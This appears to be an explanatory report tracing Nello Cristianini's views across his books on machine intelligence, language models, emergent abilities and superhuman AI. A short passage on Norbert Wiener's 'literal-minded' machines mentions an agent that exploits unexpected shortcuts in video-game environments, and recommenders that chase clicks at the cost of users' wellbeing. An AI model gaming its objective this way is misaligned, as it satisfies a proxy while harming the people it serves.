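# Nello Cristianini on machine understanding and superhuman AI, from The Shortcut to Sovrumano

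## Cristianini's background and the argument of The Shortcut

Nello Cristianini is an Italian computer scientist, professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Bath, and the author of four books for general readers about the kind of intelligence machines have. The first, *The Shortcut* (2023), explains how software became intelligent by exploiting statistical patterns, without thinking as people do. *Machina Sapiens* (2024), *Sovrumano* (2025, Italian for "superhuman") and *Forma mentis* (2026) examine what language models understand and whether machines can exceed human intelligence. A language model is a system trained to estimate which words are likely to come next in a text, or which are missing from it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made such systems famous. Cristianini developed the argument of *The Shortcut* before that release and those of the later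 books after it. This report examines whether he changed his mind or turned to a different subject.

Cristianini was born in Gorizia in 1968 and has a degree in physics from Trieste, a master's from Royal Holloway, University of London, and a doctorate from Bristol. Before moving to Bath, he was an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Davis, and a professor of AI at Bristol, according to his author profile at The Conversation. He and John Shawe-Taylor wrote two standard textbooks, *An Introduction to Support Vector Machines* (2000) and *Kernel Methods for Pattern Analysis* (2004). He later turned to the automated analysis of newspapers and social media, and then to the philosophy and regulation of AI.

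A kernel is a function that takes two items, such as emails, and returns a number for how alike they are. A support vector machine keeps some labelled examples xᵢ (yᵢ = +1 for spam, −1 for the rest), learns a weight αᵢ for each, and classifies a new email x by the sign of Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, a weighted vote among the examples. The designer can build some knowledge of the domain into the choice of kernel k, but does not need a theory of spam. Cristianini noted in *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that most modern machine learning works this way, with numbers inside the model that do not estimate quantities with a precise meaning in a theory. *The Shortcut* therefore describes a change in AI that Cristianini helped bring about.

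### A definition that fits hens and YouTube

The book's argument depends on its definition of intelligence. In *La scorciatoia*, an interview by Schiaffonati (2023) for the Italian magazine *Mondo Digitale*, Cristianini defined intelligence as the ability to pursue a goal and behave sensibly in new situations that have no ready-made solution. His example is a hen that has to cross a road, perhaps to get away from a fox. He also borrows the psychologist Jean Piaget's definition of intelligence as knowing what to do when you don't know what to do.

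Cristianini deliberately leaves consciousness, emotion and culture out of the definition, because intelligence existed on Earth long before people did. In the book, he also finds it in plants, in ant colonies and in recommender systems, which are programs that choose what to show each user by learning from what users did before. He told Schiaffonati that a brief interaction with a new user is enough for YouTube or TikTok to learn how to get that person to click. This fits the definition because the system behaves in a way that suits its goal, getting clicks, even though the user is new.

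In the 2019 paper, Cristianini partly accepts the objection that a recommender has no goal of its own. Software agents, he says, have goals only because somebody has defined success and failure for them, or because they pick up such a measure from observing users. Goals of this kind are enough for his purposes. Under the definition, an engineer can test whether a machine is intelligent by giving it new cases and scoring the result. A good score leaves open whether the machine comprehends anything.

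The definition also ties intelligence to an agent's environment. *Finding Order in the World*, the book's third chapter, opens with the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gills when touched but gradually stops doing so if similar touches continue. Such learning is useful only where the past is some guide to the future. An agent can anticipate the consequences of its actions if its environment is regular, but without regularities it has nothing to learn.

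### The three shortcuts

For decades AI researchers tried to build machines that used explicit reasoning, which they took to be the human strong point. They expected to derive a translation program from a theory of language, much as engineers design a spacecraft from the laws of physics. This work produced expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, but not usable translation or vision. The first shortcut began in the late 1990s, when researchers in one field after another gave up on rules and settled for statistical relations that predicted well enough.

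To see why this works, suppose a bookshop has 10,000 customers, of whom 400, or 4 per cent, have bought a guide to wildflowers. Of the 500 who bought a beekeeping manual, 150, or 30 per cent, also bought the guide. When a new customer buys the manual, the shop's program shows them the guide, because the estimated chance of a sale has risen from 4 to 30 per cent. The program contains no information about bees or flowers, and it would work equally well if serial numbers replaced the titles. It doesn't require an explanation of why beekeepers like wildflowers, even if someone could give one.

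Language looks like a harder case, because grammar seems to require rules. In *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it*, Cristianini (2023) credits the breakthrough to Frederick Jelinek, an engineer at IBM. Others had similar ideas earlier, he writes, but Jelinek was probably the first to make the method "really work, and stick", with statistical language models that he developed while working on machine translation. Cristianini calls them the ancestors of all GPTs, the family of models behind ChatGPT. He also repeats a remark of Jelinek's, which he places in the early 1990s: "Whenever I fire a linguist, our systems performance goes up". It may have been a joke, but the work at IBM did move away from the rules of language. In *The shortcut* (2024), a lecture at the London School of Economics, Cristianini again presented the first statistical language models as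 a major shortcut.

The simplest such model is a table of word pairs. In a large collection of text, the word "dogs" might occur 1,000 times, followed 40 times by "bark" and once by "barks". The word "dog" might occur 2,000 times, followed 60 times by "barks" and 4 times by "bark". The model would estimate the probability of "bark" after "dogs" as 40/1,000, or 4 per cent, and that of "barks" as 0.1 per cent. After "dog", the estimates would be 3 per cent for "barks" and 0.2 per cent for "bark". The table gets the agreement of noun and verb right although it contains no concept of a noun, a verb or a plural. To write a text, the program uses the table to pick a likely next word, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

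The same table shows the limits of simple counting. After "the dogs behind the gate", a model that uses only the previous word looks up the counts for "gate" and loses the information that "dogs" is plural. Using more of the preceding words helps, but most long sequences of words have never occurred before, so there is nothing to count. ChatGPT also repeatedly predicts a word and appends it, but it uses a large neural network instead of a table, and the network has to give sensible estimates for sequences that nobody has ever written. The word-pair table doesn't show what the network must learn to do that.

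Giving up rules created a need for examples, and examples made to order are expensive. So researchers took data "from the wild", meaning data that people had already produced for other reasons. The classic statement of this second shortcut is a 2009 paper by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, which Cristianini quotes at length. They attributed the success of speech recognition and machine translation to the large number of existing examples of the behaviour that engineers wanted to automate. By contrast, people don't routinely mark the parts of speech in a sentence, so researchers have to pay skilled annotators, who often disagree.

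A learning program also needs feedback on which of its outputs were good. Users dislike filling in forms about this and often do not know exactly what they want, so the third shortcut was to watch what they do. Cristianini finds an early case in a 1996 paper by Boyan, Freitag and Joachims on search engines, whose designers recorded which results people followed instead of asking them for ratings. Since each result came with a detailed abstract, a click was decent evidence of relevance. Amazon's "people who bought this also bought" uses purchases in the same way. In both cases the designers cannot observe what users want, so they use behaviour as an easily collected proxy instead of relying on stated preferences.

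Cristianini does not regret these shortcuts. He argues in the 2019 paper that without the first, researchers would still be struggling to write rules for telling a cat from a dog. Without the other two, they would be paying for huge datasets before knowing whether the data would help, and repeatedly asking users for ratings.

### What the book denied and what it left open

The subtitle, *Why Intelligent Machines Do Not Think Like Us*, is partly meant to calm people. Cristianini writes in the 2023 article that a reader who accepts that machines "have become intelligent without thinking in a human way" has less reason to expect machine intelligence to evolve towards some form of consciousness.

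Cristianini's wording on understanding varies. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), which appeared two days before the book's publication date, he puts the spell checker, the recommender and ChatGPT in one class, since in each case "knowing what to do, and not knowing why, was deemed sufficient". The engineers made that judgement, having stopped trying to model the behaviour they wanted to reproduce. In the article, two months later, he writes instead about the software, saying that the auto-complete feature in a messaging app can guess the next word without understanding the user's goals. The 2019 paper describes systems that complete a task by forming "a sort of implicit model", without the computer needing to "explicitly represent, or understand" the contents of a text.

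The historical record supports the claim that the engineers worked without a theory of language, and the word-pair table shows that a machine can predict well without understanding. Neither claim proves that machines built this way understand nothing. A system whose makers gave it no theory of language might still form something like one during training, and the phrase "implicit model" allows for that. In the same 2019 paper, Cristianini writes that the new medium formed by the web and its software agents "partly understands the content of our communications". This passing remark is weak evidence of his view, but he probably would not have written it if he believed that statistical machines understand nothing.

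*The Shortcut* accepts that machines can outdo people. Its fourth chapter, *Lady Lovelace Was Wrong*, disputes Ada Lovelace's 1843 claim that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. The counterexample is AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat champions at the board game Go with moves that its makers could not explain. Machines that learn from experience can work in domains for which people have no theory, and the chapter suggests that this may be their main advantage. In the AIhub interview, Cristianini calls AlphaGo superhuman and asks whether the same could happen in science. He also asks whether the "social machines" formed by billions of people interacting online might count as superhuman agents, and leaves both questions open. The book's ninth chapter, *Social Machines*, compares these systems to ant colonies, where intelligence may belong to the colony as a whole rather than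 to any individual ant.

In December 2023, Cristianini told Schiaffonati that some machines are already well above humans at chess, Go and many other tasks, but that it is a mistake to imagine a "universal" intelligence towards which they are all moving. He said that no intelligence can work on every problem and in every environment.

He gave no proof in the interview, but a standard argument fits what the book says about regularity. Suppose an agent has seen the string 0101 and must guess whether the next symbol is 0 or 1. The next symbol is 0 in one possible world and 1 in another, so any rule the agent follows is right in one and wrong in the other. Over all possible strings of a given length, counted equally, every rule is right exactly half the time. An agent can do better than chance only by relying on the regularities of its own world, and the same rule will do worse than chance in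 some other world.

The argument is sound, but a machine able to do everything that people can do would have to succeed only in the environment that people inhabit, which is full of regularities, and not in every conceivable one. The claim of December 2023 is therefore compatible with machines that surpass people at everything people can do. Cristianini did not say so at the time. In March he had asked whether it was realistic to imagine "general intelligence", and what that would even mean.

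### Literal-minded machines

The dangers in *The Shortcut* come from the recipe itself. The fifth chapter, *Unintended Behaviour*, starts from a worry of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines). Wiener compared machines to a talisman in an old horror story that grants wishes in a "literal minded" way, giving people what they ask for regardless of what they intended. The story is W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), which Wiener retold in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), as Arbesman recounts. In it, a family wishes for money and receives it as compensation for their son's death. The eighth chapter, *The Glitch*, has a modern version in which an agent learns to play video games by experiment and finds unexpected shortcuts by exploiting properties of its environment that people may not know about.

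The designers of the recommender systems that people use every day wanted satisfied users but, because satisfaction is hard to observe, made clicks the target instead. A click may reveal a preference or a weakness, something that a person cannot resist but would not endorse on reflection. Cristianini points out that the agent cannot distinguish the two, and either one raises its score. In the 2023 article he cites the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. In 2022 a coroner partly blamed her death on an algorithm that had shown her harmful material she had not asked for.

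The book also has a chapter on persuasion, which describes what Cristianini calls the Rosetta Stone method. A campaign has the age, address and similar details of everyone in a city, and it surveys the opinions of a small sample. The sample serves as the parallel text on the stone. An algorithm uses it to learn how demographic details relate to opinions, then guesses the opinions of everyone who wasn't surveyed. Cristianini told Schiaffonati that marketing firms do this routinely. In 2017 newspapers reported that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to infer psychological traits and target electoral advertisements.

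Cristianini did not claim to know how much harm all this does. He wrote in the fifth chapter that so far "the damage has been contained". He listed worries about wellbeing, addiction and polarisation to AIhub, then asked how many scientific studies of them anyone had completed. He wanted the facts settled before legislators acted.

The last chapter is titled "Regulating, Not Unplugging". Cristianini told Schiaffonati that going back is impossible, because societies have dismantled part of the earlier infrastructure and competitors have no reason to give the technology up. It would also be irresponsible, because people benefit from the technology in medicine, education and free translation. "Licences and inspections are not a taboo," he added. In the book he calls above all for auditability, meaning that engineers should design an agent so that others can inspect it.

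The 2019 paper had gone into more detail and offered a remedy for each shortcut. Lawmakers could require explainable models in some fields, even where these are less accurate. They could have datasets certified for particular uses, so that text good enough for correcting spelling is not used to teach a machine what "nurse" means. And they could restrict some systems to learning from what users deliberately tell them. Cristianini called the burden of making such repairs the field's "ethical debt", and he doubted that anyone would take on all of it.

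Inspection is the weakest part of the plan. The first shortcut produced machines that hold no explicit reasons for their decisions, so an inspector may have none to examine. Cristianini saw this difficulty. He told Schiaffonati that people want to hand over the labour of understanding and also keep control, and that he expected them to take the easiest way out and accept machines they do not understand, with some anxiety and loss of autonomy. In 2023 the Italian privacy authority blocked ChatGPT over personal data and factual errors, then settled for disclaimers and changed terms, which he saw as a possible preview. His slogan that May was "good laws, not doomsaying". The risks he discussed in 2023 did not include the loss of human control to a machine more capable than people in every respect.

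### An argument older than ChatGPT

*The Shortcut* came out in March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT, but its argument is much older. The paper that describes all three shortcuts is dated October 2019, and AIhub's *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (2020) summarised it the following May. Doppiozero reports that Cristianini gave a public lecture for the publisher Il Mulino on 6 November 2021 about why the earlier AI programme had stalled.

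It is less certain when he finished the book, since he gave no date in either of the 2023 interviews. A bookseller's record for *The Shortcut* lists a Library of Congress number that begins with 2022, so the book was already in production that year. Most of it was therefore very probably complete before ChatGPT appeared, though late changes are possible.

This affects how much weight to give the March 2023 interview. When Cristianini put ChatGPT in a class with spell checkers, he was applying a theory he had developed from recommenders and older translation software to a new system he had had about three months to look at. By 20 June, in a video interview for FBK Magazine, he was discussing how GPT works, whether statistical algorithms can understand the world, and "emergent" abilities, which are skills a model was not explicitly trained for that appear as the model and its data grow.

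## Machina Sapiens and what language models changed

Il Mulino published *Machina sapiens* in March 2024, a year after *The Shortcut*, and CRC Press published an English edition in August 2025. Cristianini opens the book by admitting that neither he nor anyone else yet knows how ChatGPT and similar systems really work, a passage Donghi (2024) quotes in *Turing alle spalle*. In *The Shortcut*, engineers did without a theory of language because they could get good results without one. By 2024 they also lacked a theory of the machine itself, which had skills that nobody had trained it for.

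### From the Transformer to GPT

Cristianini tells the story as a row of falling dominoes. The first fell in December 2017 at a conference in Long Beach, where few people noticed *Attention Is All You Need*, a Google paper on machine translation that introduced a neural network design called the Transformer. The big news there was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself to play Go better than any earlier program.

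After "the dogs behind the gate", the word-pair table could no longer use "dogs" to predict the next word. The Transformer solves this problem. It represents each word by lists of numbers, and when it reaches "gate", it scores every word so far for relevance to what comes next. The score is q·k/√d, where q is a list computed from "gate", k is a list computed from the word being scored, and d is the length of the lists. The network takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to get weights that add up to one. If "dogs" scores 3, "gate" scores 1 and the other three words score 0, then "dogs" gets a weight of about 78 per cent, "gate" about 11 per cent and the others about 4 per cent each. The network blends information from the five words in these proportions, so the plural "dogs" strongly influences the next word. Training adjusts the numbers that produce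 the scores.

Most earlier translation networks read a sentence one word after another. A Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. This suits graphics processors, chips that were originally made for video games and do many small calculations in parallel, so the Transformer could learn from far more text. *Macchine e noi* (Bonasera, 2025) quotes Cristianini as writing that the new algorithm found useful regularities in enormous quantities of text "without human intervention".

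The second change came in 2018, when OpenAI split training into two phases. Until then, engineers usually trained a system from scratch for each new task, using examples that people had labelled for it. Labelling is expensive. According to *L'algoritmo, la scimmia e lo specchio* (Fontanin, 2024), a detailed study of Cristianini's first two books, he puts the world market for it at around two billion euros in 2023. In the first phase, pre-training, the network reads raw text and learns to predict each word wᵢ from the words before it. Training adjusts the network's settings to make the sum of log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) over the whole text as large as possible. This needs no labels, because the next word in the text is the right answer. In the second phase, fine-tuning, engineers continue training on a much smaller set of labelled examples for the task they care about.

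The name GPT stands for "generative pre-trained Transformer". OpenAI's 2018 paper reported that the method beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 standard tests. One of the largest gains, 8.9 percentage points, was on a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short story, although pre-training had included no such exercise. Cristianini considers this transfer the important result, because knowledge from a generic text and a generic task helped with tasks that normally need costly data.

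With GPT-3, in 2020, users could often skip the fine-tuning as well. If a user typed three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model would often continue with the right French word, without any change to its internal numbers. Cristianini calls learning from very few examples "a new kind of behaviour", not a change in quantity, and compares it to the way children and animals learn. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because GPT-3 had already been trained on a large part of the web, which surely included many bilingual lists, while a child can pick up a word at first hearing without that preparation. Still, GPT-3 was new in letting users set it a task like this without retraining it.

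Companies then competed to build larger models, and these did things that smaller ones could not. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

### Agent, model and algorithm

Cristianini separates three layers that people easily confuse. ChatGPT is the agent, which converses with the user. GPT-3 is an example of the model that such an agent uses to decide what to write. The Transformer is the algorithm that produces the model from text. (Strictly, the Transformer is the design of the network, and a separate procedure trains it.)

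These layers help to explain the opening admission. Google published the Transformer's design and code, so the algorithm is known. But Cristianini says the new abilities come from the algorithm's interaction with a huge quantity of data, and that nobody can find them by reading the code. Fontanin quotes his comparison with biology. A Transformer can correctly be described as billions of virtual neurons, just as a person can be described as cells, but describing the cells does not explain why people and horses behave differently.

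A chapter called "Autopsy of an Alien" explains how GPT-3 writes. The model is a stack of 96 modules, each passing its output to the next. Cristianini calls the modules identical. They share a design, but training gives each one its own parameters. The first module receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of 12,288 numbers. Every module uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens and then transforms each list separately. After the last module, the network turns the final list into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. The program appends one of them and runs the longer sequence through the stack again, repeating this for each token of the answer. Cristianini describes the output as the most plausible continuation, but programs often draw at random from the likely tokens, so the same question can get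 different answers.

GPT-3 has no separate database of facts or component that plans sentences. If it reliably gets a fact right, the information must be somewhere in the 175 billion numbers that training adjusted.

### From the missing word to the murderer

The book's central argument concerns what a machine needs to predict well. One of its examples is the sentence "The Earth orbits around the …". Grammar would allow "table", but preferring "Sun" takes some knowledge of astronomy. Psychologists call this gap-filling exercise a cloze test, and people's scores on it correlate well with their scores on multiple-choice tests. A harder case is the end of a detective story, where the missing word is the murderer's name. It seems that the machine must have followed the plot to fill that gap.

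The way these models learn gives the argument some support. During training, the penalty for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the next word names the culprit in a story with eight equally plausible suspects. A model that has not followed the story can do no better than give each suspect a probability of 1/8, for a penalty of 3 bits. A model that gives the culprit 90 per cent receives a penalty of only 0.15 bits. Training therefore favours any change to the network that helps it keep track of motives and alibis, although nobody specified this as a goal.

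Cristianini then turns to world models. An agent needs some model of its environment to choose among possible actions. A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is to make sense. Since language describes the world, he argues, the same model can be used to judge whether a situation is possible, probable or impossible, even if nobody has observed it. Twenty years ago, he writes, researchers might have expected to model language and the world separately and then combine the two. He now wonders whether the distinction between understanding the world and understanding language is "arbitrary", and whether another kind of mind would draw the boundary elsewhere.

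The argument shows that knowledge of the world would help a predictor, but not that a given predictor has acquired it, because there are easier ways to get many of the same answers. The training text may include reviews that name the murderer. Detective novels also follow conventions, such as making the least suspicious guest guilty, and a model could exploit these without following the alibis. And very few of the words in a novel depend on the solution, so a network could achieve a low average penalty without ever solving a mystery. Naming the murderer in a famous novel is therefore almost no evidence of such knowledge. It would be much stronger evidence if a model named the right person in many unpublished stories, and changed its answer when someone altered a single alibi.

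*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) argues that a language model represents the world indirectly, through what a society of people has put into words, each person having an internal model gained through the senses. On this account, language models can still have a great deal of knowledge, but where people tend to describe the world wrongly, a model that predicts their words well should be wrong too.

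Simple cases suggest that the boundary between language and the world is real. The hen that crosses a road to escape a fox has some grasp of the world but no language. The word-pair table gets "dogs bark" right but contains no information about dogs. Cristianini's suggestion is more plausible for a large language model, which learns only from text and may not need to store facts about grammar differently from facts about planets.

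### The evidence of 2023

Cristianini takes his question from Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. The book has a chapter on a "global Turing test" and discusses *Human or Not?*, an online game in which players have two minutes to decide whether they are chatting with a person or a program. AI21 Labs, which made the game, reported in 2023 that players talking to a program recognised it 60 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Two minutes is a short time to judge, and a 2025 experiment provided better evidence. Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?* describes the experiment, in which people compared GPT-4.5 with a human being. When the model was told to play a persona, they took it for the human in 73 per cent of the conversations.

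Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Cristianini told Lombardo (2024), in *Da Alan Turing a Gpt*, that Turing's forecasts about words like "intelligence" and "understanding" had come true. He may be right, but those forecasts were about how people talk, and people can be wrong about machines.

The book's more direct evidence is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists the model's scores on exams designed for people. On the SAT, a test for admission to American universities, it scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics. On a simulated bar exam for lawyers it scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed in about the top tenth of candidates. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had been in the bottom tenth. OpenAI looked for exam questions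 that also appeared in the training text, scored each exam with and without them, and reported the lower result. Eric Martínez argued in 2024 that the bar ranking was too high, since the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it. He put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a more typical group, though its score was still a pass. GPT-4 was in the bottom 5 per cent on Codeforces, a site that sets new problems for each of its programming contests. This is a reason to doubt that its exam scores measured a general ability to deal with new situations.

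In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research invented tasks to try to prevent GPT-4 from relying on memorised answers. They asked an early, text-only version of the model to draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognisable animal. When they removed the horn, altered the code and asked the model to put the horn back, it placed the horn on the head. This is hard to explain if the model had only stored a finished drawing. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. Cristianini has a chapter called "The First Sparks". The paper is suggestive, but much of it consists of striking examples that the researchers selected, and outsiders could not test the version of the model they used. Microsoft was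 also a major investor in OpenAI.

The book also cites GPT-4's poor result on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions in 38 categories. Lin, Hilton and Evans chose the questions because people often get them wrong. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. Cristianini compares an accuracy of 94 per cent for people with about 60 per cent for GPT-4. The comparison is inexact because the people wrote their own answers, while OpenAI used a multiple-choice version. When Lin and colleagues tested earlier models, the largest were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models that predict human text better also reproduce human misconceptions more faithfully.

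OpenAI also reported that, after pre-training alone, GPT-4 did only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5. Most of its advantage appeared after further training in which people rated its answers. The raters are unlikely to have taught it the facts about coughing and several hundred other misconceptions, so it had probably picked up much of the relevant information in pre-training but learned to predict the popular answer anyway. If so, a wrong answer from a language model is also weak evidence about what information it contains.

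These results are now of historical interest. In September 2024 Cristianini already pointed to newer models that solve problems through intermediate steps. *Verso un'etologia dell'IA* (Donghi, 2026) recounts that in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the level of the best contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new every year. It was reasonable in 2023 to suspect that language models succeed only on questions they have seen before, but that suspicion no longer fits the evidence.

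### What Cristianini says about the shift

Cristianini came closest to explaining his change of emphasis in an interview with the London School of Economics, published two months before the book. Anthony (2024), in *Meet the Academic*, asked him to name one major development in AI. He answered that until a few years ago he might have said AlphaZero, but "now I have to say the large language models of the GPT class". He chose them because a model trained only to predict missing words had acquired skills such as completing syllogisms and answering questions.

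Anthony also asked whether machines can understand. Cristianini said yes, after noting that "This may be a matter of words." In his view, if you know what to expect from your environment after observing it, and can imagine the outcome of situations you have not observed, you comprehend something of how it works. He saw no reason why a machine should not do this, in a different way from people. Like his definition of intelligence, this one is based on ability and leaves out consciousness. Someone who thinks that understanding requires experience or a body can accept all the evidence about GPT-4 and still reject his conclusion.

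In the same interview he said that "we" can translate documents without understanding their contents or the laws of language, a remark that would fit in *The Shortcut*. The two statements are consistent if "we" means the engineers. By contrast, Cappelletti's interview for Red-Eye World three months earlier (October 2023) said that a machine told not to discriminate doesn't understand context or intentions. But that sentence is the interviewer's paraphrase, and its examples are statistical algorithms in general and YouTube in particular, so it does not establish that he changed his mind about language models that winter.

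He was more direct after the book came out. Di Giacomo (2024), in *L'IA ha saputo conquistare il segreto della conoscenza*, asked him what had been truly unexpected. He replied that the researchers who started this line of work in 2017 were working on translation and did not expect to have a mechanism that could reason about mathematical problems seven years later. He added that surprises are good for science because "in this way we can revise our theories", but didn't say which of his own theories he had revised, if any. He said that the machines' understanding is different from ours and without consciousness, but is still a kind of understanding because it produces valid solutions to the same problems. He also softened the book's Italian subtitle, which says that the algorithm "stole the secret of knowledge from us". He suggested that it might be better to say it had taken away our monopoly,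 because people have lost nothing and are no longer the only ones with an advanced knowledge of the world.

The publisher's advertising is less careful than Cristianini and is not good evidence of what he believes. According to the blurb for the English edition, *Machina Sapiens* (2025), the models have "an understanding of the world and language" that makes them capable of reasoning and planning. The blurb omits the qualifications he gives in interviews. Heos.it's *Machina sapiens. L'algoritmo che ci ha rubato il segreto della conoscenza* (2024) reprints the Italian blurb, which does not use the word "understanding" but raises the question of whether people who set out to build something are now creating "someone".

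### Did the abilities appear suddenly?

Cristianini told Anthony that the new skills "only appear after a certain amount of data has been seen". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had already challenged such claims in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that sudden jumps in ability often come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose that the right answer to a problem is ten tokens long, that the grader gives no credit for a partly correct answer, and that errors are independent. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As models grow, p might rise steadily:

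| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

In a graph of the right-hand column, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the left-hand column shows gradual improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored arithmetic by how close each answer was to correct, the GPT-3 models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

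This explains many of the jumps well, though perhaps not all. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models stay at the level of guessing until their prediction error falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. But the argument from prediction to world models does not depend on sudden jumps. A model trained to predict text that becomes able to add numbers has gained a skill its makers did not explicitly train, even if it gained that skill gradually.

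*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) raises a different objection, that having many capabilities is not the same as being intelligent. A pocket calculator has many capabilities, all of them engineered. Emergent intelligence, as the paper defines it, would mean that a model forms simplified internal descriptions and uses them to solve a broad range of problems. According to the paper, this is unproven for language models. Exam scores can't settle the question because it concerns what happens inside the network, which is the subject of *Forma mentis*.

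Whether improvement is sudden matters much more for the last part of *Machina Sapiens*, where Cristianini raises the possibility of a "critical mass". The Pirelli Foundation's *Machina sapiens vs Homo sapiens?* describes this as a size beyond which a machine's performance begins to accelerate. If the jumps in test scores came from how the tests were scored, they would be poor evidence for such a threshold. But Cristianini presents critical mass as a question, and his worry does not depend on the answer. He asks how anyone can predict what these systems will do as they grow when nobody can explain what they have already done.

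## Sovrumano and the case for machines beyond human intelligence

*Machina Sapiens* ended with the question of whether machines were approaching a critical mass. *Sovrumano* (2025) is about what might follow. Cristianini told Feltri (2025), in *Where Artificial Intelligence Has Already Surpassed Us*, that the title *Sovrumano* sounds dramatic but refers only to a machine more capable than a person.

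*Sovrumano* has three parts. The first covers narrow AI, systems that do one well-defined task very well. The second covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The third covers superintelligence (ASI), a still hypothetical machine that would exceed people in every cognitive respect and might do things they cannot conceive of. CRC Press announced that the English edition, *Superhuman*, would be published on 3 November 2026.

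### "Yes, but"

The first part describes much the same sequence in one field after another. A machine beats people, they struggle to believe it, and the machine improves until nobody can compete. Donghi (2025), in *La superintelligenza artificiale*, sums this up as overtaking, disbelief and distance. In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol apologised for being "so weak" after a third loss to AlphaGo, and no human player can compete with today's Go programs. Chess had followed the same pattern after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

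The stages can be decades apart. In 1962 Arthur Samuel's draughts program beat Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut. Four years later it lost all eight of its games against the two contestants for the world title. Programs did not rival the best players until the 1990s, so someone who had relied on the pattern in 1962 would have been about thirty years early.

Cristianini also criticises the reply "yes, but machines will never do X". In 1950, Alan Turing listed examples of X, including having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He remarked that people usually offered no support for such claims. He suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly and did one limited job.

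Some of Turing's examples, such as using words properly, have since become tests that a machine can take. Others concern experience, and Cristianini accepts that nobody can observe a machine's emotional life, if it has one. Donghi adds a newer example, a self-driving car that can cope with Los Angeles traffic. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public there in 2024.

This record is a good reason to distrust claims, made without an argument, that machines will never do something. But Cristianini's pattern generalises from past machines in fields where the machine eventually won, so it can't show that machines will succeed at every remaining task.

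### What the machines won at ImageNet

The book's main example is image recognition. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perceptual skills of a one-year-old. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li began in 2007, let researchers measure progress on the harder problem. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the annual contest based on it. Each program trained on about 1.2 million images, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. It had five guesses per image and scored a point if one matched the official label.

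In 2012 AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, improved on the previous year's record by almost ten percentage points. To find out how well a person would do, Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 images and then classified 1,500. The contest's organisers reported his result and that of a second person, who had practised on only 100 images, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

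| Contestant | Official label among five guesses |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 93.3% |
| Karpathy, 1,500 images | 94.9% |
| Second person, 258 images | 88.0% |
| Either person right, 204 images | 97.6% |
| ResNet, 2015 | 96.4% |
| SENet, 2017 | 97.8% |

Cristianini's figures are therefore right, but "human performance" here means that of one well-prepared man. The second person did worse than GoogLeNet. Both people classified the same 204 images, and the share that at least one of them got right was higher than ResNet's share on the full test, but the sample is too small to show whether the pair or ResNet was better.

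Kaiming He's team at Microsoft had already passed Karpathy with a program that came before ResNet. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94 per cent, against Karpathy's 5.1. That lead of 0.16 percentage points could easily be due to chance, because the sampling error on 1,500 images is about 0.6 points. ResNet's lead of 1.5 points later that year is much harder to attribute to chance.

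The people and the programs also found different images difficult. GoogLeNet got about 102 of Karpathy's 1,500 images wrong, and Karpathy got about 76 wrong. Both were right on 1,352, so at least one was wrong on the other 148, and both were wrong on only about 30. Karpathy had trouble with fine distinctions, such as those among the dataset's 120 kinds of dog, and sometimes forgot that a category existed. A program trained on hundreds of pictures of every category has an advantage in both respects.

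Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for nearly 40 per cent of images, people chose another label at least as often as the official one. A program can learn from its training images how the official labels tend to be assigned, while a person who sees a photograph of a desk has to guess which object on it the label refers to.

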